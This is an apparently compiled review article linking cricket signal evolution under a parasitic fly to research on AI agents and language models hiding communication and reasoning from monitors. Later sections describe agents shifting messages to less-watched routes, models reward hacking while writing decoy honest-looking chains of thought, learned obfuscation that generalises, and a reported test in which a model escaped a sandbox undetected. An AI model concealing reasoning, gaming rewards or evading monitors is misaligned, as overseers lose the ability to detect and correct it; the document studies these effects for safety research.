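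*Sexual signal loss* (Zuk and colleagues, 2018) reports that the flatwing mutation spread through the Kauai population in about 20 generations, or five years. According to later work, more than 95% of males there are silent. The speed is approximate because nobody saw the first flatwing male, but it is very fast for the loss of a mating signal.

Flatwings were almost completely protected. Researchers who dissected wild males found fly larvae in more than 30% of those that could sing and in fewer than 1% of flatwings.

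Zuk and colleagues report that silent flatwing males seek mates by moving towards a singing male, settling near him and intercepting females that his song attracts. Some males with normal wings do the same, so the tactic does not depend on the mutation. As long as another male is singing, silence therefore has a higher payoff for these crickets than for túngara frogs, and higher than the zero assumed in the payoff model.

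Females also made the change easier. Tinghitella, Broder and colleagues (2021) note in *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal* that Hawaiian females are far less demanding about courtship than females elsewhere in the species' range. If they had mated only with males that sang, the mutation might have disappeared even though it protected males from the fly.

The fly's arrival and the loss of song are very unlikely to be a coincidence. A similar mutation appeared on Oahu a few years later, and genetic evidence indicates that flatwing arose independently at least twice. In a recent survey, males with wings that silence or greatly weaken their song were common at every Hawaiian site, but biologists have not recorded them elsewhere in the cricket's range, where the fly is absent.

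### Where silence pays

*Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets* (Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether silent male crickets do better where there are more flies. The researchers sequenced the genomes of 300 males from 11 sites on three islands and ran 489 ten-minute trials with fly traps. Traps that played cricket song caught 415 flies, while an equal number of silent traps caught one.

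They then estimated that a silent male, by avoiding flies, has a reproductive lifespan on average 2.08 times as long as a singer's. But an earlier study had estimated that silence reduces his success in attracting mates to 0.609 of a singer's. Multiplying the two gives about 1.27, an average advantage of 27% for the silent male.

The average covers sites with very different conditions. Silence was strongly favoured at three sites, where flies were numerous. At one Kauai site, song attracted only one fly in 36 trials, and the estimate for a silent male fell to 0.61, so singing was clearly better. At the other seven, the better choice varied from night to night. These figures are rough because Rayner and colleagues had to use lifespans and infection rates from related crickets and assume that silent males lose the same number of mates everywhere.

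The genomes provide separate evidence. Forty genetic variants varied in frequency with the number of flies at a site, and 33 of them lay near the region associated with curly-wing, another mutation that nearly silences males. The flatwing region showed no such cluster. Rayner and colleagues suggest that flatwing's several independent origins may have blurred the pattern, or that flatwing may have spread too long ago for the pattern to still be detectable.

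At three of the 11 sites, no male had been able to sing for several years, so silent males had no singers whose females they could intercept. The crickets still found each other somehow. Tinghitella and colleagues mention that crickets raised with little song walk more and respond more strongly to the songs they hear, which may help.

Flies came to recorded song at these silent sites too. They may live on other singing crickets or fly in from elsewhere. A male that regained his song would still be in danger, even though his own population had been silent for years. Similarly, an overseer could still penalize an agent that returned to detectable signals, if the monitor remains in place while it catches nothing.

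This is the clearest case of an eavesdropper changing a signal, and the change was to silence. A flatwing male relies on another male to call to females and risk attracting the fly, rather than signalling to them in a way the fly can't detect.

### Purring and rattling males

The quieter songs that appeared later are better candidates for covert communication. Tinghitella's group first found purring males on Molokai. By 2021 the group had found them in five populations on three islands, including some long-studied populations that had few or none before 2017. The purr covers a wider range of pitch than the typical song and varies greatly from male to male.

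Tinghitella and colleagues tested whether the sound reaches females without reaching flies. They released wild-caught females in a long box with a speaker and recorded whether the females moved towards it. For the flies, they set out 80 groups of three traps, with each trap in a group playing a different sound.

| Sound | Level at 1 m | Trials in which the female approached | Flies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
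| Typical song | 70 dBA | 78.3% | 47 |
| Purring | 53 dBA | 19.1% | 1 |
| White noise | 53 dBA | 9.2% | 0 |

(The unit dBA is decibels adjusted to human hearing. A difference of 17 means that the purr has about a fiftieth of the power.)

Females approached purrs about twice as often as noise, so they were responding to something in the sound. With their response to noise subtracted, purrs were about a seventh as effective as the typical song at attracting females. Purrs attracted only about a fiftieth as many flies as the typical song. Purrs played without the typical song nearby caught three flies at 78 traps, still only about a fifteenth of the typical song's rate.

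On these numbers, purring easily meets the condition for a hidden channel to be worthwhile, because it loses a much smaller share of the females than of the eavesdropping flies. But the comparison favours purring, because the females started less than two metres from the speaker, while the flies had to find it in an open field. A female in the same field might never come close enough to hear it. The playback was also at the loud end of recent recordings, so real purrs may attract fewer females and flies.

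There is little sign yet that males and females have co-adapted. When Tinghitella and colleagues played eight different purrs, between 17% and 21% of females responded to each, with no clear favourite. If females had evolved a preference for purring, one might expect them to respond more to some purrs than to others. But females from Molokai, where biologists first noticed purring, responded more than other females in a related test. That could be an early step towards co-adaptation, or the result of growing up among purring males.

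Rattling males are louder, at about 60 dBA. In *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals*, Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) played rattling, purring, typical song and silence to females from Hawaii, Australia and French Polynesia. Hawaiian females responded strongly to rattling, whether wild-caught or laboratory-raised. Wild females from the other two regions ignored most songs, but laboratory-raised ones, which had grown up in silence, responded much more to rattling and typical song. Females from all three regions rarely approached purring.

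A new song can catch on more easily in Hawaii because many females there already respond to a wide range of songs. Welsh and colleagues think that Hawaiian females lost the ability to adjust their choosiness to local conditions after the species reached the islands. A shortage of audible males may have favoured less choosy females, in which case the fly helped make females more receptive to new songs as well as changing the males' songs. The experiment can't establish this, because the regions differ in many ways besides flies.

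The new songs matter less once a pair meets. In staged encounters cited by Welsh and colleagues, Hawaiian females accepted 57% of purring males, 60% of rattling males and 40–50% of silent ones.

Biologists disagree about what to call these males. Welsh and colleagues describe purring and rattling as new but weak signals, while Rayner and colleagues group all the new wing types together as "male-silencing". The difference matters because selection is favouring a covert signal only if purring spreads by attracting females that a silent male would miss. If it spreads because it is almost silent, selection is favouring less signalling, and the few females that respond are a bonus.

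Rattling is better supported than purring as a useful signal, but less well supported as a private one. In tests by Wikle's group, Hawaiian flies could respond to rattling at a distance where purring was slightly too faint for them.

To settle the question, researchers would need to count the offspring of purring, rattling and silent males living in the same field with the same flies. Tinghitella and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the females' responses affect reproductive success in the wild. For now, purring is a plausible case of selection for covert communication, and probably the best one in which biologists have watched the signal spread.

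### Cases that nobody records

Bernal and colleagues argue from the many defences animals have against eavesdroppers that eavesdropping must usually harm the signaller. They may be right, but we can't tell from a list of defences how often eavesdropping produces one. Biologists tend to investigate and report a strange new song more readily than a population that kept singing the same song after a predator arrived.

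Selective publication could exaggerate how often eavesdropping leads to fainter songs. In an invented example, an eavesdropper reaches 100 populations. Ten develop a fainter song, 20 fall silent, 20 die out and 50 don't change. If biologists report eight of the populations with fainter songs and five of the unchanged ones, fainter songs will look more common than no change, though they are only a fifth as common. Nobody knows the real numbers.

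Populations that die out are especially easy to miss. Rayner and colleagues estimate from the genomes that the number of breeding crickets fell steeply around the time the fly arrived. They found no crickets on recent visits to two sites that once had dense populations. The fly may not have caused those two losses, but if eavesdroppers sometimes wipe out a population before a quieter signal can spread, biologists who arrive later will study only the populations that survived.

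New signals can also disappear while the species survives. Tinghitella and colleagues suggest that songs like purring may be "ephemeral blips" that researchers cannot detect by comparing living species. A quiet song that appeared a thousand years ago and then died out would probably have left no recognizable trace in the wings of today's crickets.

Independent cases are hard to count within Hawaii too. Rayner and colleagues found genetic signs that crickets have moved between islands, so some of the five purring populations may have received the trait from others instead of evolving it separately.

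Researchers can also miss signals that are hard to detect, which biases the evidence in the other direction. Ryan's group long overlooked the swordtails' ultraviolet stripes, and anyone searching for crickets only by ear would have concluded that the Kauai population had disappeared. Covert signals could be more common than the literature suggests, even if the known cases exaggerate how often a new eavesdropper leads to one.

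A better estimate would start with the eavesdropper and follow every population it reached, whether or not the population's signals changed. This is very difficult in the wild but much easier with artificial agents, provided that experimenters report every training run, including those in which the agents stopped communicating or never started.

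## Do jointly trained agents hide their messages when an observer costs them reward?

Many experiments on hidden messages between learning agents use a referential game, a form of the Lewis signalling game. A speaker (the sender) sees several pictures, knows which one is the target and sends a message. A listener (the intended receiver) sees the pictures and the message and has to pick the target. Both earn a reward if the listener is right. As in other Lewis signalling games, the two agents usually have to develop their own code.

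An observer creates monitoring pressure by reading the message and making its own guess, and the pair loses reward if that guess is right. Suppose there are four pictures, and the pair gains 1 when the listener is right and loses 1 when the observer is. If the listener and observer both understand every message, the pair earns nothing. If the messages are meaningless, each is right a quarter of the time, and the pair again earns nothing on average. If the listener understands every message and the observer understands none, the observer is still right a quarter of the time by chance, so the pair earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on average.

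This game is therefore designed to reward hiding, and the experiments mainly test whether agents can find a code that works. The agents also need some advantage over the observer, such as a secret key, because an observer with the same information as the listener could learn to read the messages just as well.

### Alice, Bob and Eve

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) studies the problem with three agents. Alice has to tell Bob which of two messages she received, and Eve sees everything that Alice sends. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve doesn't have. They gain reward when Bob recovers the message and lose reward when Eve does.

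The researchers compared two ways of training the agents. In separate training, each agent learns only from its own observations and actions. In centralized training, each agent has a critic, a component that judges its actions using what all the agents observe and do. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training of Alice and Bob | Training of Eve | Bob correct | Eve correct |
|---|---|---|---|
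| Centralized | Centralized | 96.5% | 52.1% |
| Centralized | Separate | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| Separate | Centralized | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Separate | Separate | 92.7% | 67.6% |

With centralized training, Bob understood almost every message and Eve did little better than guess. With separate training, Eve recovered about two-thirds of the messages, and against the better-trained Eve, Bob did no better than she did. How well pairs hid their messages under the same penalty therefore depended on the learning algorithm. Every pair faced the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much it changed their messages, although a pair without the penalty would have had no reason to use the key.

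*Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports results on the same task with other algorithms. Three did well early in training, but two of these lost reward as Eve improved.

An observer can also reduce a team's reward without leading it to hide its messages. In *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simulated predators learned to coordinate a hunt by sending messages, and they did significantly worse when their prey could overhear. The paper suggests encryption as future work, so the predators evidently did not develop it in response to the lost reward.

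Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022), in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, studied the game with a speaker, a listener and an adversary. Their agents developed covert signalling when they had extra training time or shared knowledge about the adversary. Training against an adversary also produced languages with fewer messages, and those messages more often had several meanings. Ambiguity could protect a message if only the listener can tell which meaning applies. But a pair with fewer, more ambiguous messages may simply be communicating less, so ambiguity alone is weak evidence of a hidden code.

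The speakers and listeners in these adversarial games share a goal, whereas two pricing agents are still rivals. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied how far the two sides' interests diverged. Sender and receiver had different targets on a circle, and each was rewarded when the receiver's guess landed near its own. The further apart the targets were, the less information the messages carried, with almost none at 120 degrees. In a separate negotiation game, communication emerged only if both agents could benefit from it, much as in Noble's simulations. The games with Alice and Bob may therefore overstate how easily rival sellers would develop a hidden code.

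Agents that share a language model may find covert communication easier. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) instructed models that can process images to communicate covertly in a referential game with ten pictures. When sender and receiver each made up a code without seeing the other's, a GPT-4o receiver paired with a GPT-4o sender still picked the right flag up to 71% of the time. The best pairs of different models did about 30 percentage points worse on average. This suggests that similar models start with some shared conventions. The researchers didn't train or penalize the models, so the study can't show whether monitoring pressure selects for covert communication.

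### Misleading the observer

An observer's poor score doesn't prove that a message is secret. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, Ahilan and Dayan (2020) trained agents on the Alice, Bob and Eve task, partly from stored experience. Some of that experience contains messages in codes that the sender has since changed. Their technique replaces each old message with the one the sender would send now, which helps an agent adapt as the others change.

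Alice and Bob would earn a reward of 1 if Bob was always right and Eve always wrong, and 0.5 if Bob was always right and Eve guessed at random. Pairs that used the technique against an Eve that did not use it earned more than 0.5, so Eve was doing worse than guessing. The pairs had ignored the key. Instead, Alice had learned to exploit Eve's habits by sending messages that led Eve to the wrong answer and Bob to the right one.

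Ahilan and Dayan then removed the key, and these pairs still did very well. Pairs trained the same way as Eve earned nothing without the key because they could not adapt faster than she could. When Eve had the technique and the pair didn't, the pair's reward fell.

If Eve chooses between two messages and is wrong 70% of the time, she could be right 70% of the time by reversing her answers. What she intercepts still contains information about the message, but she has learned to misread it. The message is secret only if an observer without the key does no better than chance, however long it trains. One way to check is to stop training the pair and let a new observer try to learn their code.

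The Eve that scored 44.4% in Lowe and colleagues' results may also have been misreading some messages. The key probably did matter when all three agents had centralized training, because Ahilan and Dayan found that pairs without a key gained no advantage over an equally well-trained Eve. Retraining the monitor might therefore be enough to expose a pair that relies on its habits, but not a pair that uses a secret key well.

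### Charging for every message

An overseer who can't tell which messages are harmful could penalize all of them. A coded message would then carry the same penalty as a readable one, so the agents could keep more reward only by sending fewer messages.

Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, tested this with a speaker that guides a listener through a maze. At each step the speaker sends one of five symbols. One is blank and has no penalty. In the versions with a fixed penalty, each of the other symbols has a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the listener reaches the goal. The shortest route takes nine steps, so with a penalty of 0.05, a speaker that sends a non-blank symbol at every step of that route incurs a total penalty of 0.45.

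When the penalty applied from the start, speakers sent few messages early in training, and very few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. The pairs that succeeded used fewer messages than pairs without a penalty.

In another version, messages were free at first, and the charge then rose in stages as the pairs became reliable or after a time limit. These pairs solved the maze about as well as unpenalized ones but sent only slightly fewer messages. Kalinowska and colleagues note that once a pair had a working code, the pair seemed unlikely to change it even as the charge grew.

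Many of those messages were unnecessary, because a listener that could see the squares just ahead needed help only at the maze's two junctions. In a third version, the listener had to give up a move to ask for a message, and it learned to ask about twice per run without failing more often. Agents could therefore learn to manage with few messages, but pairs under the rising penalty kept sending ones they didn't need. This is probably because dropping a message spares the speaker only a small penalty, while a listener that is used to the message may take a wrong turn without it.

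The timing of a penalty on messages matters because messages become more valuable as the pair learns to use them. Agents penalized from the start may learn to stay silent before they learn to communicate, whereas a pair with a working code has much more reward to lose by stopping. Monitoring from the start may therefore prevent communication that later monitoring would fail to end. However, the maze had no observer and no way to send messages at a lower penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a late penalty would push agents towards a hidden channel.

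### The monitored prisoner's dilemma

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Liu, 2026), a preprint from March, argues that monitoring changes how agents communicate but does not eliminate collusion. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent has an incentive to betray the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In Liu's version, the reward for cooperating is higher when a picture shows an even digit. One agent sends symbols to the other, and a monitor tries to predict the second agent's choice from them. Liu counts successful cooperation as collusion if the monitor can't interpret the symbols well.

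Over five training runs per condition, the two agents' joint reward averaged 9.007 without monitoring and 9.037 with a fixed monitor. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Liu takes this as a sign that the agents had adapted to the monitor and kept colluding.

A p-value of 0.35 means that a difference at least this large would appear about 35% of the time if monitoring had no effect on reward. It doesn't show whether the agents hid their messages. They may have evaded the monitor, but they could have earned the same reward by communicating openly and rarely triggering a penalty, or by triggering it and making up the loss elsewhere.

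The scoring rule makes open communication a plausible explanation. Liu's collusion score is the joint reward divided by the sum of the monitor's accuracy and 0.1, and the penalty starts when the score exceeds 12. In the one run that Liu reports in detail, the fixed monitor's average accuracy was 0.858. With a joint reward of 9.04, the score would be about 9.4. If the fixed monitor used this rule, a pair that cooperated and sent readable messages would usually have received no penalty.

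The paper also contradicts itself. Its abstract reports no significant reduction in reward under the fixed monitor, but a later passage reports a significant one (p < 0.05), even though the monitored agents earned slightly more. Another test did not show that the two averages were equivalent to within 0.2 (p = 0.41). Yet the averages differ by only 0.03, and rewards varied so little between runs that a test across the five runs should have found them equivalent. The rewards are also hard to reconcile with the stated payoffs, which allow a pair at most 10 points for an even digit and 6 for an odd one. An average of 9 would require about three-quarters of the digits to be even.

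Liu's full defence uses a changing pool of monitors, imposes heavier penalties and sometimes scrambles the agents' symbols. Its monitors had an average accuracy of 0.938, compared with 0.858 for the fixed monitor. Each figure comes from a single run. The comparison also can't show that monitoring made messages harder to read, because that would require measuring accuracy on agents that faced no penalty. The full defence's figure also averages three monitors in each round, which would smooth out one monitor's brief failures even if the agents behaved the same.

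A monitor's high accuracy may not mean that the messages are readable. Under the full defence, the most common symbol sequences preceded cooperation 100% of the time. If the second agent almost always cooperates, even meaningless sequences will almost always precede cooperation, and a monitor that ignored the symbols and always predicted cooperation would be right almost every time. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the agents hid anything.

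### When one route is less closely watched

Few experiments with jointly trained agents vary the penalty or the chance of detection while keeping everything else the same. *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (Liu and Xia, November 2026) comes closest, and it shares an author with the prisoner's dilemma study.

In the main experiment, the sender knows which of four targets is correct. It sends one of eight symbols by either a public or a "shadow" route, and the receiver sees both the symbol and the route. The sender and receiver also share a random key that the monitor can't see. They earn a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the correct target.

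The researchers first trained 40 pairs of agents without monitoring, in two batches of 20, and 39 pairs developed a working code. They then copied each pair and continued training the copies under different conditions, so any later differences between the copies came from the conditions. In one condition, the pair lost 0.80 reward for each message the monitor inspected.

| | Public route | Shadow route |
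|---|---|---|
| Messages that arrive | 98% | 84% |
| Cost of sending | 0 | 0.08 |
| Messages inspected | 90% | 5% |
| Average value without monitoring | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Average value with monitoring | 0.26 | 0.72 |

(The last two rows are calculations from the figures above them and leave out lucky guesses.)

The agents learned to avoid the public route without being told how often the monitor inspected each one. Without monitoring, they sent 14% of messages by the shadow route in both batches. With monitoring, they sent 80% that way in the first batch and 70% in the second. The receiver still picked the right target 91% of the time, and its accuracy fell by nearly 60 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the messages, so it was using them.

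Each pair sent one message per episode, so the larger share also meant more messages on the shadow route. This meets the report's test because the penalty made communication through a poorly monitored medium more common, and the receiver still acted on the messages. However, the experimenters had provided the shadow route, so the agents only had to learn to prefer it. The result doesn't show that agents would discover a route nobody had designed.

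Liu and Xia also tested a monitor that learned to read the symbols and penalized the agents only when it confidently identified the target. When this monitor concentrated on the public route, the agents again moved most of their messages to the shadow route. When it could inspect up to 95% of messages on both routes, they sent only about 27% by the shadow route. The agents kept communicating, and the monitor could identify about 98% of the targets.

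Under this closer monitoring, a readable message would have reduced the pair's reward by up to about 0.73 on average, leaving roughly 0.25, about what the pair could earn by guessing. A code based on the secret key could have preserved nearly the full reward, but none of the 40 pairs developed one that met the researchers' criteria. The agents already had a code that the monitor could read without the key, so a sender that switched to a keyed code would at first have had no receiver that understood it, as in the payoff model. This obstacle remained even though the keyed code would have earned almost four times as much reward.

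Liu and Xia got a similar result in a smaller experiment with Alice, Bob and Eve. None of their five runs trained on reward alone produced a confidential code. In four of them, neither Bob nor Eve did better than chance, and in the fifth both read every message. When Liu and Xia taught the agents a code directly, Bob read everything and Eve could only guess. So the agents could use a secret code but had not found one by themselves. Lowe and colleagues' centralized training did produce one, so the failure may depend on the algorithm or the length of training.

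In another game, the researchers first helped the sender learn a code, then varied the size of the monitoring penalty. Using the shadow route reduced reward by 0.5. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the share of messages on the shadow route went from almost none to almost all. When the monitor covered both routes, a penalty of 8 reduced the receiver's success by 49 percentage points. Both results fit the payoff model.

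A large enough penalty can also end established communication. In a further experiment, the sender could choose to send nothing, and every message on either route carried a penalty of 1.10, which was more than the reward for a correct answer. Of 20 pairs, 18 stopped sending entirely and two still sent a message about half the time. Kalinowska and colleagues' pairs may have kept their codes because the penalty was small compared with the value of reaching the goal.

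Silence can carry information. Before the penalty on messages, these pairs sent a message only about 71% of the time, yet the receiver was right 94% of the time, so silence probably stood for one of the four targets. The penalty doesn't directly apply to silence, although it may make the code as a whole not worth using.

When Liu and Xia penalized the outcome, at 1.10 for each correct answer, the receiver was right only 19% of the time in one batch and 14% in the other, below the 25% expected from guessing. To score that far below chance, the receiver must have some information about the target. An overseer who looked only at the falling score could easily think that communication had stopped.

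In all of Liu and Xia's monitored conditions, the penalty began after the agents had learned to communicate. Starting it earlier might prevent any code from forming, as in the maze, or might let the agents build the key into their first code. To find out, experimenters would need to vary the penalty's size and when monitoring starts, and give the agents both a key and a less closely watched route.

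## What happens when a language model is trained against a monitor that reads its text?

As a language model writes its chain of thought, everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for its next step, so the text is a message from the model to its own later steps. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) also describes hidden reasoning as a model passing information to its future self. If a monitor reads the text during training and the model loses reward for what the monitor finds, the model is under the same kind of pressure as the two pricing agents.

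Experiments on one model leave out the second agent, which has to learn the sender's convention. Small jointly trained agents often failed at this step. For example, none of Liu and Xia's 40 closely monitored pairs developed a code based on their secret key. In a single model, the same parameters write the text and respond to it, so training can change the writing and the response together. Results from one model may therefore understate how hard it is for two agents to start communicating covertly.

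Unlike the pricing agents, which gain nothing by staying silent, a single model loses nothing by staying silent if it can work out its answer without writing anything down. If a penalized thought disappears from the chain of thought and the behaviour continues, the model may have hidden the thought in the text, which counts as covert communication, or simply stopped writing it, which does not.

### Cheating that the model stops mentioning

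Most of these experiments use tasks on which a model can cheat by collecting the reward through a shortcut the developer didn't intend. In the best-known study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought. According to Skaf and colleagues' summary, the penalized reasoning disappeared but the model kept cheating. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that Baker and colleagues did not show that the model used the altered text to reason. The result therefore fits the model omitting the penalized reasoning at least as well as it fits the model hiding that reasoning in its text.

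Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran a similar experiment with a clear comparison between penalized and unpenalized training. They trained small language models on three tasks. In the coding task, the model could see two of the tests its program had to pass, so it could write a program that passed those two without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language that a computer can check, and was rewarded for anything that compiled, even if it was unrelated to the original statement.

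In some runs the model received only the task reward. In others it received extra reward if a second language model read its chain of thought and judged that it wasn't cheating.

On the coding task, the monitor reduced cheating for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps. The model then learned to write reasoning that looked honest and went back to cheating. On the other two tasks, the model wrote honest-looking reasoning before a cheating answer even without the monitor, and adding the monitor made this happen sooner and more often. On all three tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell further when its verdict affected the reward, but the penalty also slowed the rise in cheating.

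This meets half of the report's test, because concealment became more common than in the matched runs. The other half is that the receiver still acts on the hidden information, and here the evidence points the other way. Anwar and colleagues estimated how much the chain of thought influenced the answer:

*informativeness = log P(answer, given its own reasoning) − log [average P(answer, given the reasoning from each of 16 attempts)]*

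Informativeness is calculated from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability after the reasoning that led to it, and an average of 30% across the reasoning from all 16 attempts at the problem, informativeness is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reasoning makes no difference, it is zero. A code that only the model could read would raise informativeness, but informativeness fell on all three tasks, and fell further with the monitor. The honest-looking text therefore seems to have been more a decoy than a coded message. Informativeness also falls if a model gives the same cheating answer on every attempt, so the drop doesn't completely rule out a code.

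An overseer who measured only readability would have missed the problem. Anwar and colleagues had another language model score the final chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how completely the reasoning accounts for the answer. Legibility was above 3.9 with and without the monitor. Coverage was higher with the monitor than without it on the coding task (1.7 versus 0.8) and the mathematics task (3.3 versus 2.1), and it was about 1.0 in both cases on the Lean task. Perhaps coverage rose because the invented working appeared to account for more of the answer.

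The experimenters made it easier for the models to discover how to cheat by training the coding model on a few examples beforehand and putting hints in the mathematics model's instructions. The results therefore show how a penalty affects cheating that a model already knows about, but provide little evidence of how often a model would come up with it on its own.

### Carry-over to new tasks

Learned concealment would matter more if it extended to behaviour that no monitor had penalized. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* tested whether it does, using two small models and four kinds of multiple-choice question. Each question contained leaked information about which answer would earn the reward. The instructions told the model to ignore the leak, but training rewarded it for using the leak and penalized it for mentioning this in its chain of thought.

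The models ended up using the leak almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. When the researchers trained a model on three kinds of question and tested it on the fourth, the model could still use the leak without mentioning it. The same happened with questions in which a user held a dangerous medical belief, although no training question was about medicine.

It is much less clear how often this happens. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs. The carry-over was also weaker when the leaked information came in ordinary prose, without the labels that had marked it in training. In that test, the larger model concealed its use of the leak on only two of the four kinds of question.

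### Penalizing particular words

Skaf and colleagues used a much simpler monitor, a list of forbidden words. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and lost some of it whenever a listed word appeared in its chain of thought. The listed words normally carried information the model needed, so the researchers could check whether the chain of thought still conveyed that information.

In the first task, the model multiplied two numbers, and the list contained terms for multiplication. The researchers lengthened the list twice, eventually to about 70 terms. Each time, the model switched to a term that wasn't on the list and kept working in the same way. This timing is good evidence that the penalty caused the switches. But the substitutes were close in meaning to the originals, so they were covert only to a monitor that only matched words.

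In the second task, the model had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips without naming its sides. In successful runs, it adopted new labels with no obvious connection to the old ones. To test whether the later steps relied on these labels, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, using the same label whatever the true state of the coin. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the same opening but no label, accuracy stayed at 98%. The receiver, in this case the model's later steps, was clearly using the information, which Anwar and colleagues' experiment did not show.

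The third task was about what the characters in a story knew and believed, and the researchers penalized the model for using certain characters' names. Its score dropped when it almost stopped using names, then recovered as it developed substitutes. Two agents face a similar drop in performance when they change codes, but this experiment involved only a single model.

The model also replaced names that had never appeared in training, and it began doing so almost as soon as the penalty started. It had therefore learned a general way of replacing names, not just a substitute for each name on the list.

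The training set-up favoured these results. In the multiplication and coin tasks, Skaf and colleagues introduced the penalty only after the model had started learning the task, because they had found that hidden solutions were easier to reach from there. They also kept the model's choices unusually varied, which helps exploration. They penalised very short responses by 2, twice the reward for a correct answer, so the model couldn't escape the monitor by writing almost nothing. Even so, only one of the three runs in the final coin experiment succeeded.

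### Whether the model needs to write

The rule against short responses suggests another condition, whether the model needs its chain of thought at all, which probably matters more than the size of the penalty. None of the leaked-answer questions required written reasoning, so a model could drop the incriminating sentence and cheat just as well. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* cites earlier work by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who found that concealment is less common when a model needs a chain of thought to carry out the bad behaviour.

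If a task does require the model to write out its reasoning, the model can evade the monitor only by disguising that reasoning. This is harder than hiding a message it has already worked out. Schulz and colleagues found that language models readily learned to pass hidden messages but mostly failed to learn hidden reasoning, except on one task that made hiding unusually convenient. They add that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a deployed model.

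This protection is weakening, because newer models can do more without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

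A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but they still had difficulty sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

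In another test, AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

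These tests show how much a model could leave unwritten if a training penalty encouraged it to. None of them applied such a penalty, so they can't establish that monitoring selects for concealment. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to disguise or takes a long chain of reasoning.

Knowing about a monitor can also change what a model writes. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. This may have made them harder to monitor, since *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested a range of models, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. The agents may have been deliberately cautious, or they may have picked up the habit in training.

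### Penalties on the answer alone

One proposed safeguard is to let a monitor read the chain of thought but penalize only the final answer, so that training never directly rewards safe-looking reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, shows that such penalties can still change the reasoning in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, because each step depends on the text before it, so training reinforces both.

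For example, in an earlier note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, the same group (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) penalized a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way. The admission disappeared from its reasoning too. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that the cheating probably needed little or no reasoning, and that with only one task the model could have learned very narrow habits.

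*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* partly answers the second point. In half of its design, the penalty fell only on a summary the model wrote after its reasoning. The models again learned to use the leaked information without mentioning it in their reasoning, and this could carry over to questions they hadn't trained on. The point about easy cheating still applies, because these tasks didn't need written reasoning either.

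*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, a post by the same group as the 2026 paper, also proposes a countermeasure for each of the two effects. It reports that these made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with no loss in task performance.

Similarly, if an overseer penalized the pricing agents only for high prices and ignored their messages, training might still make the messages look more innocent, because the same model writes the messages and sets the prices. None of these studies tested this.

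### Accidental and very weak pressure

AI companies have also run this experiment by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought in RL, but it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had mistakenly done so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The programs that scored the models' work could see their reasoning. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well a monitor could read the models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

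The safety group Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which it wrote after OpenAI shared a draft with it. Letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran separate experiments, which did not change the properties of the reasoning that it examined. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than any of the released models had experienced.

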